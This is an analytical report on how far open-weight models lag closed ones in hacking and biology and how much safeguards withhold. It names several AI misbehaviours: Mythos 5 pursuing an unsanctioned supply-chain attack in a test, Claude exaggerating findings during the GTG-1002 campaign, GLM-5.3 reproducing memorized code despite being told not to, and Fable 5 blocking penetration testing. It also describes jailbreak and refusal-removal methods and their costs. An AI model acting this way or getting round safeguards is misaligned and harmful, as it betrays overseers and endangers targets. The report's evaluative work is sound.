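Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show how much the choice of benchmark can matter even within hacking. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find software flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By that measure, there was no lag. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, and in a six-hour test called ExploitGym, it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. Z.ai had a commercial reason to publish flattering figures, so the two unflattering results are probably more credible. They also fit the joint test of Kimi K3, in which the open-weight model's main weakness was turning a known flaw into full control of the target.

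### Errors that make the lag look too short

Evaluators sometimes leave out closed models that only vetted users can reach. Epoch AI counts only models with enough public test results, and it acknowledges that the leading developers don't always release their most capable models. CAISI did include Mythos Preview, a restricted model, in its tests. Suppose one developer gives vetted users a model in April, another sells an equally good closed model to everyone in June, and an open-weight model matches both in August. The lag is four months if the evaluator counts the restricted model and two months if it doesn't.

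Using release dates instead of training dates has a similar effect, because a closed model exists for some time before its developer releases it. The date chosen for the open-weight model can introduce a smaller error. Axios reported a two-week delay between GLM-5.3's launch and the release of its weights, so a lag measured to the launch is half a month shorter than one measured to the date when people could download the model.

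Safeguards can lower a closed model's scores. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. If SaferAI had counted those refusals as failures, Opus 4.7 would have looked weaker than it is and the lag would have shrunk or disappeared. This account comes from The Next Web, which got it through TechCrunch and gives no scores. CAISI and AISI reduced the problem in their joint test by having the American models' system-level safeguards switched off. In its own tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left the models' refusal training active, so a few closed scores may still be slightly low.

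Public benchmarks favour open-weight models, probably because their developers tune the models harder towards tests that everyone can see. In CAISI's software engineering results, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public benchmark, and by 36 points on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. PortBench involves a different task, rewriting a program in another programming language, so some of the increase may be due to the task and not the secrecy. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, while CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its private test. Z.ai's claim implies a coding lag of at most two months, and CAISI's result implies one of more than four.

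There is at least one counterexample. *Chinese Models Are Sometimes Better Even If Distilled* (2026) describes a private test in which models had to find and exploit flaws that the testers had already discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, which was two months older. The article repeats an allegation that Z.ai used Opus 4.6 to train GLM-5.1. One test from one team can't outweigh the general pattern, but it suggests that the difference between results on public and private tests varies by model and task.

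A model can also get the right answer from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In a set of successful runs that Irregular reviewed, code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80%, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as confirmation of what the model had already found. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so anyway. Cutting off the internet doesn't help, since the memory is in the weights. Memorization inflates an open-weight model's score, but it shortens the estimated lag only if closed models rely on memory less. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the net effect is unclear. How much memorization helps a misuser depends partly on the target, because memorized code is useful against popular open-source software but not against a company's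 private code.

Easy tests hide differences between models. On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. When every recent model scores close to full marks, an open-weight model can appear to have caught up with the newest closed one. The three CyberGym scores of around 84%, all within a point of each other, may be a milder case of this if the remaining tasks are faulty or nearly impossible.

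A token limit can also make the lag look shorter. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and fell behind Opus 4.6 only after step 11. An evaluator with a much lower token limit might have stopped both models before that point and reported a lag of four months instead of almost seven.

### Errors that make the lag look too long

A serious misuser would put more effort into an open-weight model than AISI did. They would have months to improve the instructions and tools around it, and could train it further on hacking tasks. The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not include such training. Even small changes in set-up seem to affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in CAISI's joint assessment with AISI later that month.

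Open-weight models sometimes refuse too. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's short tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a finished program functions. AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times. Scoring the first refusal as a failure would have understated the model's capability and overstated its lag.

Missing test results can also make the estimated lag too long. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to score some of the newest open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. It thought its estimate of the current gap was probably too large, because those models were likely better than DeepSeek R1, the older model that represented open weights in the index.

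Giving every model the same number of tokens also disadvantages open-weight models, because their tokens are cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs. Extra runs help little if the model always stalls at the same step, but they help much more with a model like Kimi K3, which finished the network once in ten attempts. A misuser with an open-weight model and a fixed budget who can tolerate failed attempts may therefore be less far behind than a comparison at equal tokens suggests.

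The true lag is hard to estimate because few of these errors have been measured. Epoch AI's lenient rule for a match accounts for about two months, and the difference between public and private tests can be larger. Most of the corrections that would shorten the lag assume a misuser who will put in work or pay for repeated attempts. For a novice who downloads a model and uses it without modifying it, the published lags for hacking are more likely to be too short than too long.

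### Biology

Every estimate in months described here concerns general ability, coding or hacking. AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. For biology, The Next Web reports SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. This estimate is much less precise than those for hacking, because the article gives no benchmark score and doesn't name an older closed model that GLM-5.2 matched.

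CAISI also put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI measured only compliance and detail, not correctness, so a confident wrong answer could score well. CAISI's general science tests did check correctness. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. This is another test on which scores are so close to the maximum that there is little room to show a difference between models, and answering exam questions correctly is very different from helping someone through months of laboratory work. Applying the 4 to 7 month lag for hacking to pathogens would therefore be a guess.

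## How much do safeguards withhold from misusers of a closed model?

A misuser has to wait out the full lag between closed and open-weight models only if the closed model's safeguards hold until a comparable open-weight model is released. How much the safeguards withhold depends on how much work it takes to defeat them, how much the misuser gets by doing so, and how long the access lasts.

### How long experts need

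AISI tests safeguards by posing as an attacker and trying to get answers that the developer's rules forbid. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. For each model, AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer requests about biological misuse. The older model took 10 minutes of expert time, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The newer one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

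Both attacks succeeded at similar rates. The newer safeguards made a bypass harder but withheld little from someone who had achieved one. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the jailbroken answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate the risk, because a novice may be unable to use the answer.

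The 7 hours are an expert's working time, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. A real attacker also risks losing accounts, which presumably doesn't happen to an official tester working with the developer. So 7 hours is too low for most misusers, though it may be about right for a group with several experts and a stock of accounts.

Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's staff, reported that a bypass took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI explains that developers can block a subject more freely when it has few legitimate uses, and hacking skills have many. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

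More capable models are not automatically better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work a developer puts into its defences, so a figure of 7 hours for one developer's model can't be assumed to hold for another's.

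In February 2026, after that report, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers who automate the search are limited less by skilled labour and more by computing power and the number of requests they can send before someone notices.

AISI later tested the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

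In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it sent several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts to four closed models and assumed the attacker had the same tools.

xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across chemical, biological and hacking requests, and $24 for hacking alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

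That figure is a lower bound for one set of tools. FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A ransomware gang could afford $14,000, and a state could afford it easily. But the sum would deter a curious teenager, and the search would send a suspicious amount of traffic through the attacker's accounts.

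An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If several closed models have the capability, the bypass date for misuser *m* is the earliest among them,

*B*ₘ = minₖ *B*ₘₖ,

where *k* runs over the closed models that pass the test. Only those models count. Breaking Grok 4.5 for $24 gives the attacker whatever hacking ability Grok 4.5 has, which may be less than the capability in question. But once a poorly defended model reaches a given level, another developer's strong safeguards no longer delay the arrival of that level.

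### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's vetted access makes it possible to measure what safeguards withhold. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone in June 2026, with added safeguards for hacking and biology. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, to a small number of approved partners who defend critical software.

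Anthropic screens Fable 5's traffic for hacking in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal computations, checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second AI model. That model decides whether to block them, using the probe's result as one input. On most interfaces, blocked requests then go to the older Opus 4.8, so a Fable 5 user who asks for an exploit gets at most the help Opus 4.8 can give. The difference in ability between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore a fair estimate of what the safeguards withhold when they work.

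| Anthropic's test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a flaw in open-source software and at least gaining the ability to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Stages of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine completed (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Complete exploits for Firefox flaws, out of 250 attempts | 88.4% | 8.8% |

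The safeguards withhold little help with reproducing known flaws but a lot of help with turning flaws into working attacks. For someone who only needs to find a flaw, the public date may be close to the arrival date even if nobody defeats the safeguards.

Anthropic also ran ExploitBench with Fable 5's safeguards switched on. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. The benchmark's requests don't disguise their purpose, so the result is a better guide to careless misusers than to determined ones. Anthropic concluded from its wider tests that defeating these safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

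The safeguards also block some defensive work. Anthropic sorts hacking-related work into four groups, according to SecurityBrief UK: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Fable 5 blocks the first two groups, and the second includes penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, told followers that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026).

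Anthropic changed what its safeguards block in September. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards, any Fable 5.1 user may search source code for flaws. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches of compiled programs, which lack readable code, because attackers are more likely to work that way. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, and that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

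Approved users can apply for relaxed biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic planned to offer relaxed hacking safeguards soon after launch. Anthropic also sells to all its large business customers a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs for staff to review. This gives many defenders some of the model's ability without letting them ask the model for anything they like.

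Safeguards on a closed model withhold less once a rival releases an open-weight model. Mythos 5.1 built 222 complete exploits in 410 ExploitBench attempts. In August, Anthropic had counted 50 for the open-weight GLM-5.3, apparently on the same test. A misuser who can run GLM-5.3 would gain only the difference in capability between it and Mythos 5.1 by defeating Fable 5.1's safeguards.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its safety framework. The Free Press Journal reported in September 2026 that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the hacking safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

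Vetting controls who may use the less restricted model, but the model can still cause harm. AISI had a legitimate reason to test Mythos 5, yet the model pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. AISI said in its incident report that agents in a routine test had acted against real people and organisations. No misuser was involved, so this harm falls outside the warning window, but it is a risk of giving people models with fewer safeguards.

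### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

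The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Mythos Preview and treated the quick bypass as a failure of the safety claim.

Anthropic disputed the importance of the bypass. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, Anthropic said that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak. The company had a strong commercial interest in saying so. But if its comparison is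 accurate, its argument is sound, because the safeguards let through an answer that people could already get elsewhere and the bypass gave misusers no new capability.

Anthropic says it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June got only into that margin or slightly past it. It distinguishes these from narrow jailbreaks, which release one harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which release a whole class of them.

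Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The first two criteria help show whether a capability has arrived at all, and the other two help show which misusers it has arrived for. For example, a jailbreak that needs weeks of skilled work can give an intelligence service the capability without giving it to a novice.

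We can therefore infer little from the suspension about how strong Fable 5's safeguards were. It does show that a developer can strengthen safeguards after a failure. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

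But the suspension also shut out the defenders who were using Mythos 5. Some American organisations waited two weeks, until the government approved their access on 26 June, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners on 30 June. When defenders count their warning time from the day they get access, they lose part of it during a shutdown like this.

### GTG-1002 and the difference between blocking and detecting

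A more serious failure of safeguards had occurred in 2025. In mid-September, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

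Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Ars Technica reported that outside researchers doubted the campaign was so automated. Anthropic also noted that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and they seem to have gained speed and labour more than new skills.

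Claude's refusal training did not stop the group. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the attack involved thousands of requests, often several per second. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated, closed the accounts it identified, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Blocking denies the misuser an answer, while detection comes after at least some answers have got through and can then end the access, help victims and warn others. Detection worked against GTG-1002 but blocking failed, so the capability had arrived for the group by September despite the safeguards. Defenders who first heard of AI doing this kind of work from the November report were warned about two months too late. Those who had read Anthropic's August report, about a criminal who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, had a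 few weeks' notice at most.

Detection works best against long operations with many requests. It would do much less against someone who needs a single answer, such as a correction to a laboratory procedure, because one request leaves little trace and the misuser keeps the answer even if the developer closes the account. Developers therefore have to rely more on blocking requests in biology, while they can do a good deal against hacking campaigns by monitoring accounts. Anthropic trained Fable 5's hacking classifiers mainly on long automated tasks because, it says, these make widespread abuse possible.

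Anthropic says its defences also include reviewing past use for patterns of misuse, which requires stored conversations. thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

### How long a bypass lasts

Suppose a group needs *h* days to find a bypass and can use it for *L* days before the developer closes the hole or the accounts, after which the group starts again. In the long run it has the capability for a share of the time equal to

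*L* / (*h* + *L*).

To take invented numbers, if a bypass takes one working day to find and lasts ten days, the group has the capability about 91% of the time. If the developer fixes the bypass within a day and the next one takes five days to find, the share falls to about 17%. A quick response can therefore matter as much as a strong defence. AISI credits part of the recent progress to developers who look for universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Besides the 7 hours needed to find a bypass for the better-defended model, we would need to know how long such a bypass survives in real use, which is seldom public.

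Temporary access to a capability may be enough for some misuse. A group that wants one exploit can build it in a single successful day and use it for months, but the developer hinders a group more by cutting off its access halfway through an intrusion that the model must manage for several weeks.

### What this means for different misusers

Closed models' safeguards probably work best against novices, who can seldom invent a bypass and have to rely on published ones, which the developer can also find and fix. Novices are more likely to get through when the developer is slow to do so. AISI's 10-minute success used a publicly known weakness, and FAR.AI found that some of the jailbreaks that worked on the weaker models combined pieces that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. It is reasonable to assume that a capability reaches novices with the open-weight release if the closed model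 is well defended, but the public date is a better guess if it is poorly defended.

States and other expert groups can pay for a bypass, so exposure matters more to them. GTG-1002 lost its accounts, its victims received warnings, and Anthropic publicly attributed the campaign to China. An intelligence service might therefore use a closed model with safeguards only when it is clearly better than anything the service can run itself. But GTG-1002 took that risk, and defenders who expect a state to target them should assume that it will have a capability soon after the model's public release, if not before.

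Criminal gangs fall somewhere in between. Many can afford the $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated for its strongest models, and some can hire people with the necessary skills, but they can also use weaker closed models and older open ones. For them, safeguards mainly delay the arrival of the most advanced capabilities.

AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay the point at which misuse becomes easy and widespread, though it doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It uses Toner's term "adaptation buffer" for the time gained. The argument is about broad access, so it is consistent with the evidence that experts get past safeguards earlier. A hospital worried about ordinary ransomware can count on some of this delay, but a foreign ministry probably can't, because it is more likely to face expert attackers.

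### Stolen accounts and stolen weights

A misuser can also get around safeguards by using someone else's access. In February 2025 Microsoft described a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members used customers' stolen credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. Buyers only had to find the seller and needed no skill in defeating safeguards, so one capable thief could bring the bypass date forward for many novices at once.

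Stealing a vetted organisation's account would be worse, because the thief would get the less restricted model without having to bypass safeguards. The developer could still monitor the traffic and close the account, but the thief's requests would stand out less because vetted security teams routinely ask for exploits for legitimate reasons. Each additional approved organisation also gives thieves another target, which is one reason to widen vetted access in stages.

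Whoever steals the weights has, in effect, an open model and escapes the remaining safeguards too. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and concluded that protecting them against the most capable states would need years of further investment. The formula for arrival then becomes

*A*ₘ = min(*B*ₘ, *O* + *s*ₘ, *T*ₘ + *s*ₘ),

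where *T*ₘ is the date on which misuser *m* steals the weights. This date can fall before the public release or even before the developer tells anyone about the model. The thief still needs the hardware to run it, which favours states over gangs.

There seems to be no public case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model, but weights have leaked from outsiders whom developers allowed to hold them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and The Verge reported in March that the weights were circulating online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5's weights and lets partners use the model only through its service, so partners have no copy to leak.

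Leaked weights that anyone can download have the same effect as an open-weight release, and everyone learns of the leak at about the same time. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret, so defenders could prepare for months without knowing that the state already had the model.

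## How much capability does an open model give once its safeguards are removed?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a complete copy with no developer monitoring its use, as would someone who stole a closed model's weights. A misuser has no reason to leave the refusal training in place, so a fair test of the model removes the refusals first. Tests of the released version are useful to a company that wants to know how the model will treat customers, but they can badly understate the capability a misuser gets.

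In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published software for measuring the "safety gap", their term for the dangerous capability that a model gains when someone removes its safeguards. As a case study, they removed the safeguards in several ways from two families of models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured the models' ability in biochemistry and hacking, how often they refused, and the quality of their text. The gap was wider in larger models.

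A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of harmful requests and succeeds at a share *q* of those it attempts, so that a misuser gets a useful answer to (1 − *r*)*q* of them. If the alteration changes these shares to *r*′ and *q*′, the gap is

*G* = (1 − *r*′)*q*′ − (1 − *r*)*q*.

If two models both refuse 90% of the time, and the alteration removes every refusal without reducing the model's skill, then the gap *G* is 0.9*q*, where *q* is the share of tasks the model could succeed at. A small model that could succeed at 2% of the tasks has a gap of 1.8 percentage points, and a large one that could succeed at 50% has a gap of 45 points. Equally effective refusal training therefore hides more capability in the larger model, so a test that leaves the training in place underestimates that model by more.

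The gap between a model's performance with and without safeguards can mislead, because it is zero both for a model that never refuses and for a model with no dangerous skill. The warning window depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are removed.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much stronger model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. They tested its hacking ability and its safeguards, then removed its refusals to see how much ability remained.

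On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, a success rate of 12%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview built 56, a rate of 14%. The difference is too small to mean much, because two equally good models would differ by six or more successes about half the time if the attempts were independent.

Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks from open-source projects that required the model to take control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at none. These numbers are small too. If the two GLM models were equally good, all four of their successes would have come from GLM-5.3 one time in 16, so the result suggests that GLM-5.3 is better than its predecessor but doesn't prove it.

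At a 4% success rate, a misuser who must break into one particular program will probably fail, but one who will accept any of several hundred programs can expect a success for every 25 they try.

GLM-5.3 did more when it worked with skilled people. In one session, a researcher gave it less than an hour of attention over a day. The model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. Other sessions turned up exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. Kumari reports that Anthropic told the browser's maintainer about the browser flaws and was reviewing the others for disclosure.

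The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash also produced an exploit, by combining two flaws that were already public. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Experts produced both results, and they can do far more in 20 minutes than a novice can. The $20.40 also covers only a successful run. Epoch AI's figure of roughly $1,000 for each Firefox exploit is probably a better guide to what a misuser would pay, although the targets were different.

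GLM-5.3 refused Anthropic's direct malicious request. After one simple change to the request, it complied 64% of the time, and a second simple trick raised this to 92%. An altered copy of the model complied every time. ITmedia warns that these percentages come from separate conditions and don't mean that the safeguards as released fail 100% of the time.

Anthropic reports that none of these attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is slightly uneven, because outsiders can't alter Claude's weights, and developers are most likely to have prepared for simple tricks. AISI's experts have got past the safeguards of closed models too, but that can take them hours, while GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against methods that took very little work.

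Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of computing on one chip, which cost about $4,400. The model had refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in standard collections. Afterwards, it refused about 3% in one collection, 2% in another and 12% in a third. It did as well as before on tests of scientific ability, and its scores on some hacking tests fell by a few per cent. If the refusal rate falls from 90% to 3% and the success rate falls by a twentieth, the share of requests that get a useful answer rises about ninefold (0.97 × 0.95 ÷ 0.1).

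Most misusers would not need to pay even the $4,400 for the alteration. Several developers published their own altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, so a misuser could download one for free.

### How far other testers agree

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. Of its findings, those on GLM-5.3's ability have the best outside support. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time, about four months behind the American frontier, and Anthropic said its own results broadly matched. Z.ai measured 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

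There is less evidence on safeguards, but it points the same way. Irregular tested Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.3, unaltered, and Pogorelec reports that it refused none of the 13 attack scenarios, which ran in simulated networks. In the three it completed, the model used its access to one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines, and repaired its own tools when they failed. So the refusals that Anthropic spent $4,400 to remove were mostly refusals of openly harmful requests. CAISI had seen something similar in GLM-5.2 and rated its safeguards and security "mixed".

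No government tester seems to have published a figure for the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals, but Anthropic's is plausible because other people altered the model quickly.

Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview makes GLM-5.3 look strong, because Mythos Preview was five months old when the study came out. The newer Mythos 5.1 had built more than four times as many exploits as GLM-5.3, apparently on the same test. Irregular's results for long attacks show a similar gap. The leading closed models completed 9 of 10 scenarios in one test and 12 of 12 in another, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, while GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13. The sets of scenarios differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

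With its refusals removed, GLM-5.3 gives a misuser roughly the hacking ability that worried Anthropic enough in April to keep Mythos Preview from the public, though not the ability of the autumn's best models. Anthropic acknowledges that the same ability helps defenders, who can use the model to find flaws in their own systems without asking anyone for access.

### Training a model to do harm

Removing an open model's refusals gives misusers access to its existing capabilities, and further training on harmful tasks could make it better at those tasks. OpenAI tried such training on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The developer acts as a misuser would, making the model as dangerous as it can, and compares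 the result with existing models.

For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to web browsing. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player proves a break-in by finding a hidden piece of text. Both used reinforcement learning or a similar method, in which the model tries a task many times and training makes successful approaches more likely.

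OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could train gpt-oss up to "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety framework demands stronger safeguards before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field tested, even with OpenAI's own advanced training tools. The specially trained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below High.

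The other question was whether the release would advance open-weight models in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological ability of open models but would not substantially advance it. They say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

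This is a much better test than trying the model as released, and a developer can run it while it can still withhold the weights. OpenAI probably also had better training tools than nearly any misuser at the time, so its result was a reasonable upper limit on what misusers could get from the model in 2025. That limit may not last, because the weights stay available and training methods improve, so someone may get more out of gpt-oss in 2027 than OpenAI could. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release.

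Comparing a model with the best existing open one can also miss a large increase that happens in small steps. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher than the last on a test of a dangerous capability, no single release advances the frontier by much, but open models end up 20 points better. A fixed level such as High avoids this problem, provided that the developer doesn't move it.

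Further training can teach a model to carry out a many-step technique it has only read about. It can also teach the model facts missing from its original training, or how to use tools such as a browser. This training can run without people when a computer can check the results. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, but a laboratory may need weeks to find out whether a biological procedure did. Hacking skills are therefore probably easier to improve this way than biology skills, for which training has to rely more on questions with known answers.

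Practice works best when the model sometimes succeeds. If a model succeeds at a type of task once in a hundred attempts, 1,000 attempts produce about ten successes to learn from. If it never succeeds, there is little to reinforce, and the trainer has to start with easier tasks. A stronger model may therefore gain more from the same training, so OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 can't be assumed to hold for later open-weight models.

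Those models have improved a lot. In July 2026, CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, and a month later Z.ai claimed 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 to reduce its refusals, but nobody seems to have published a study measuring how much the model gains from further training on hacking tasks. Its worst-case capability is probably higher than Anthropic's results show.

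### Finding people and steering drones

How much an open-weight model helps a misuser also depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with several Claude models on two kinds of military work: locating people from scraps of information and writing drone guidance software.

Kimi K3 came close to the best models on some of the searches for people. It did about as well as the leading models at linking fictional social media accounts that belonged to the same person in easy and medium cases, but worse in hard ones. Anthropic also asked models to estimate where real people lived from a week of their public posts. Half of Kimi K3's guesses were within 26.4 km, against 20.1 km for Mythos Preview and 31.0 km for GLM-5.2. The gap was wider for locating photographs, where the median error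 was 385 km for Kimi K3 and 37 km for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 still placed about 17% of the photographs within a kilometre, against about 24% for Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3 was much worse than Claude Opus 5 at writing guidance software for a simulated drone. Each model could revise its software after every flight. Over 540 simulated launches, Claude Opus 5's software hit the target 20% of the time, while Kimi K3's hit it 1.6% of the time, or about nine times. Anthropic notes that materials and manufacturing still limit what anyone could build.

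Anthropic has the same commercial interest here as with GLM-5.3. It calls the open models' abilities "concerning" but also reports that they were behind the frontier. Any single estimate of how far open-weight models lag would be badly wrong for at least one of these two kinds of work. The drone result also supports the finding from long hacking attacks that open models do worst when they must improve a complicated piece of work over many steps.

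### Leaving dangerous material out of the training

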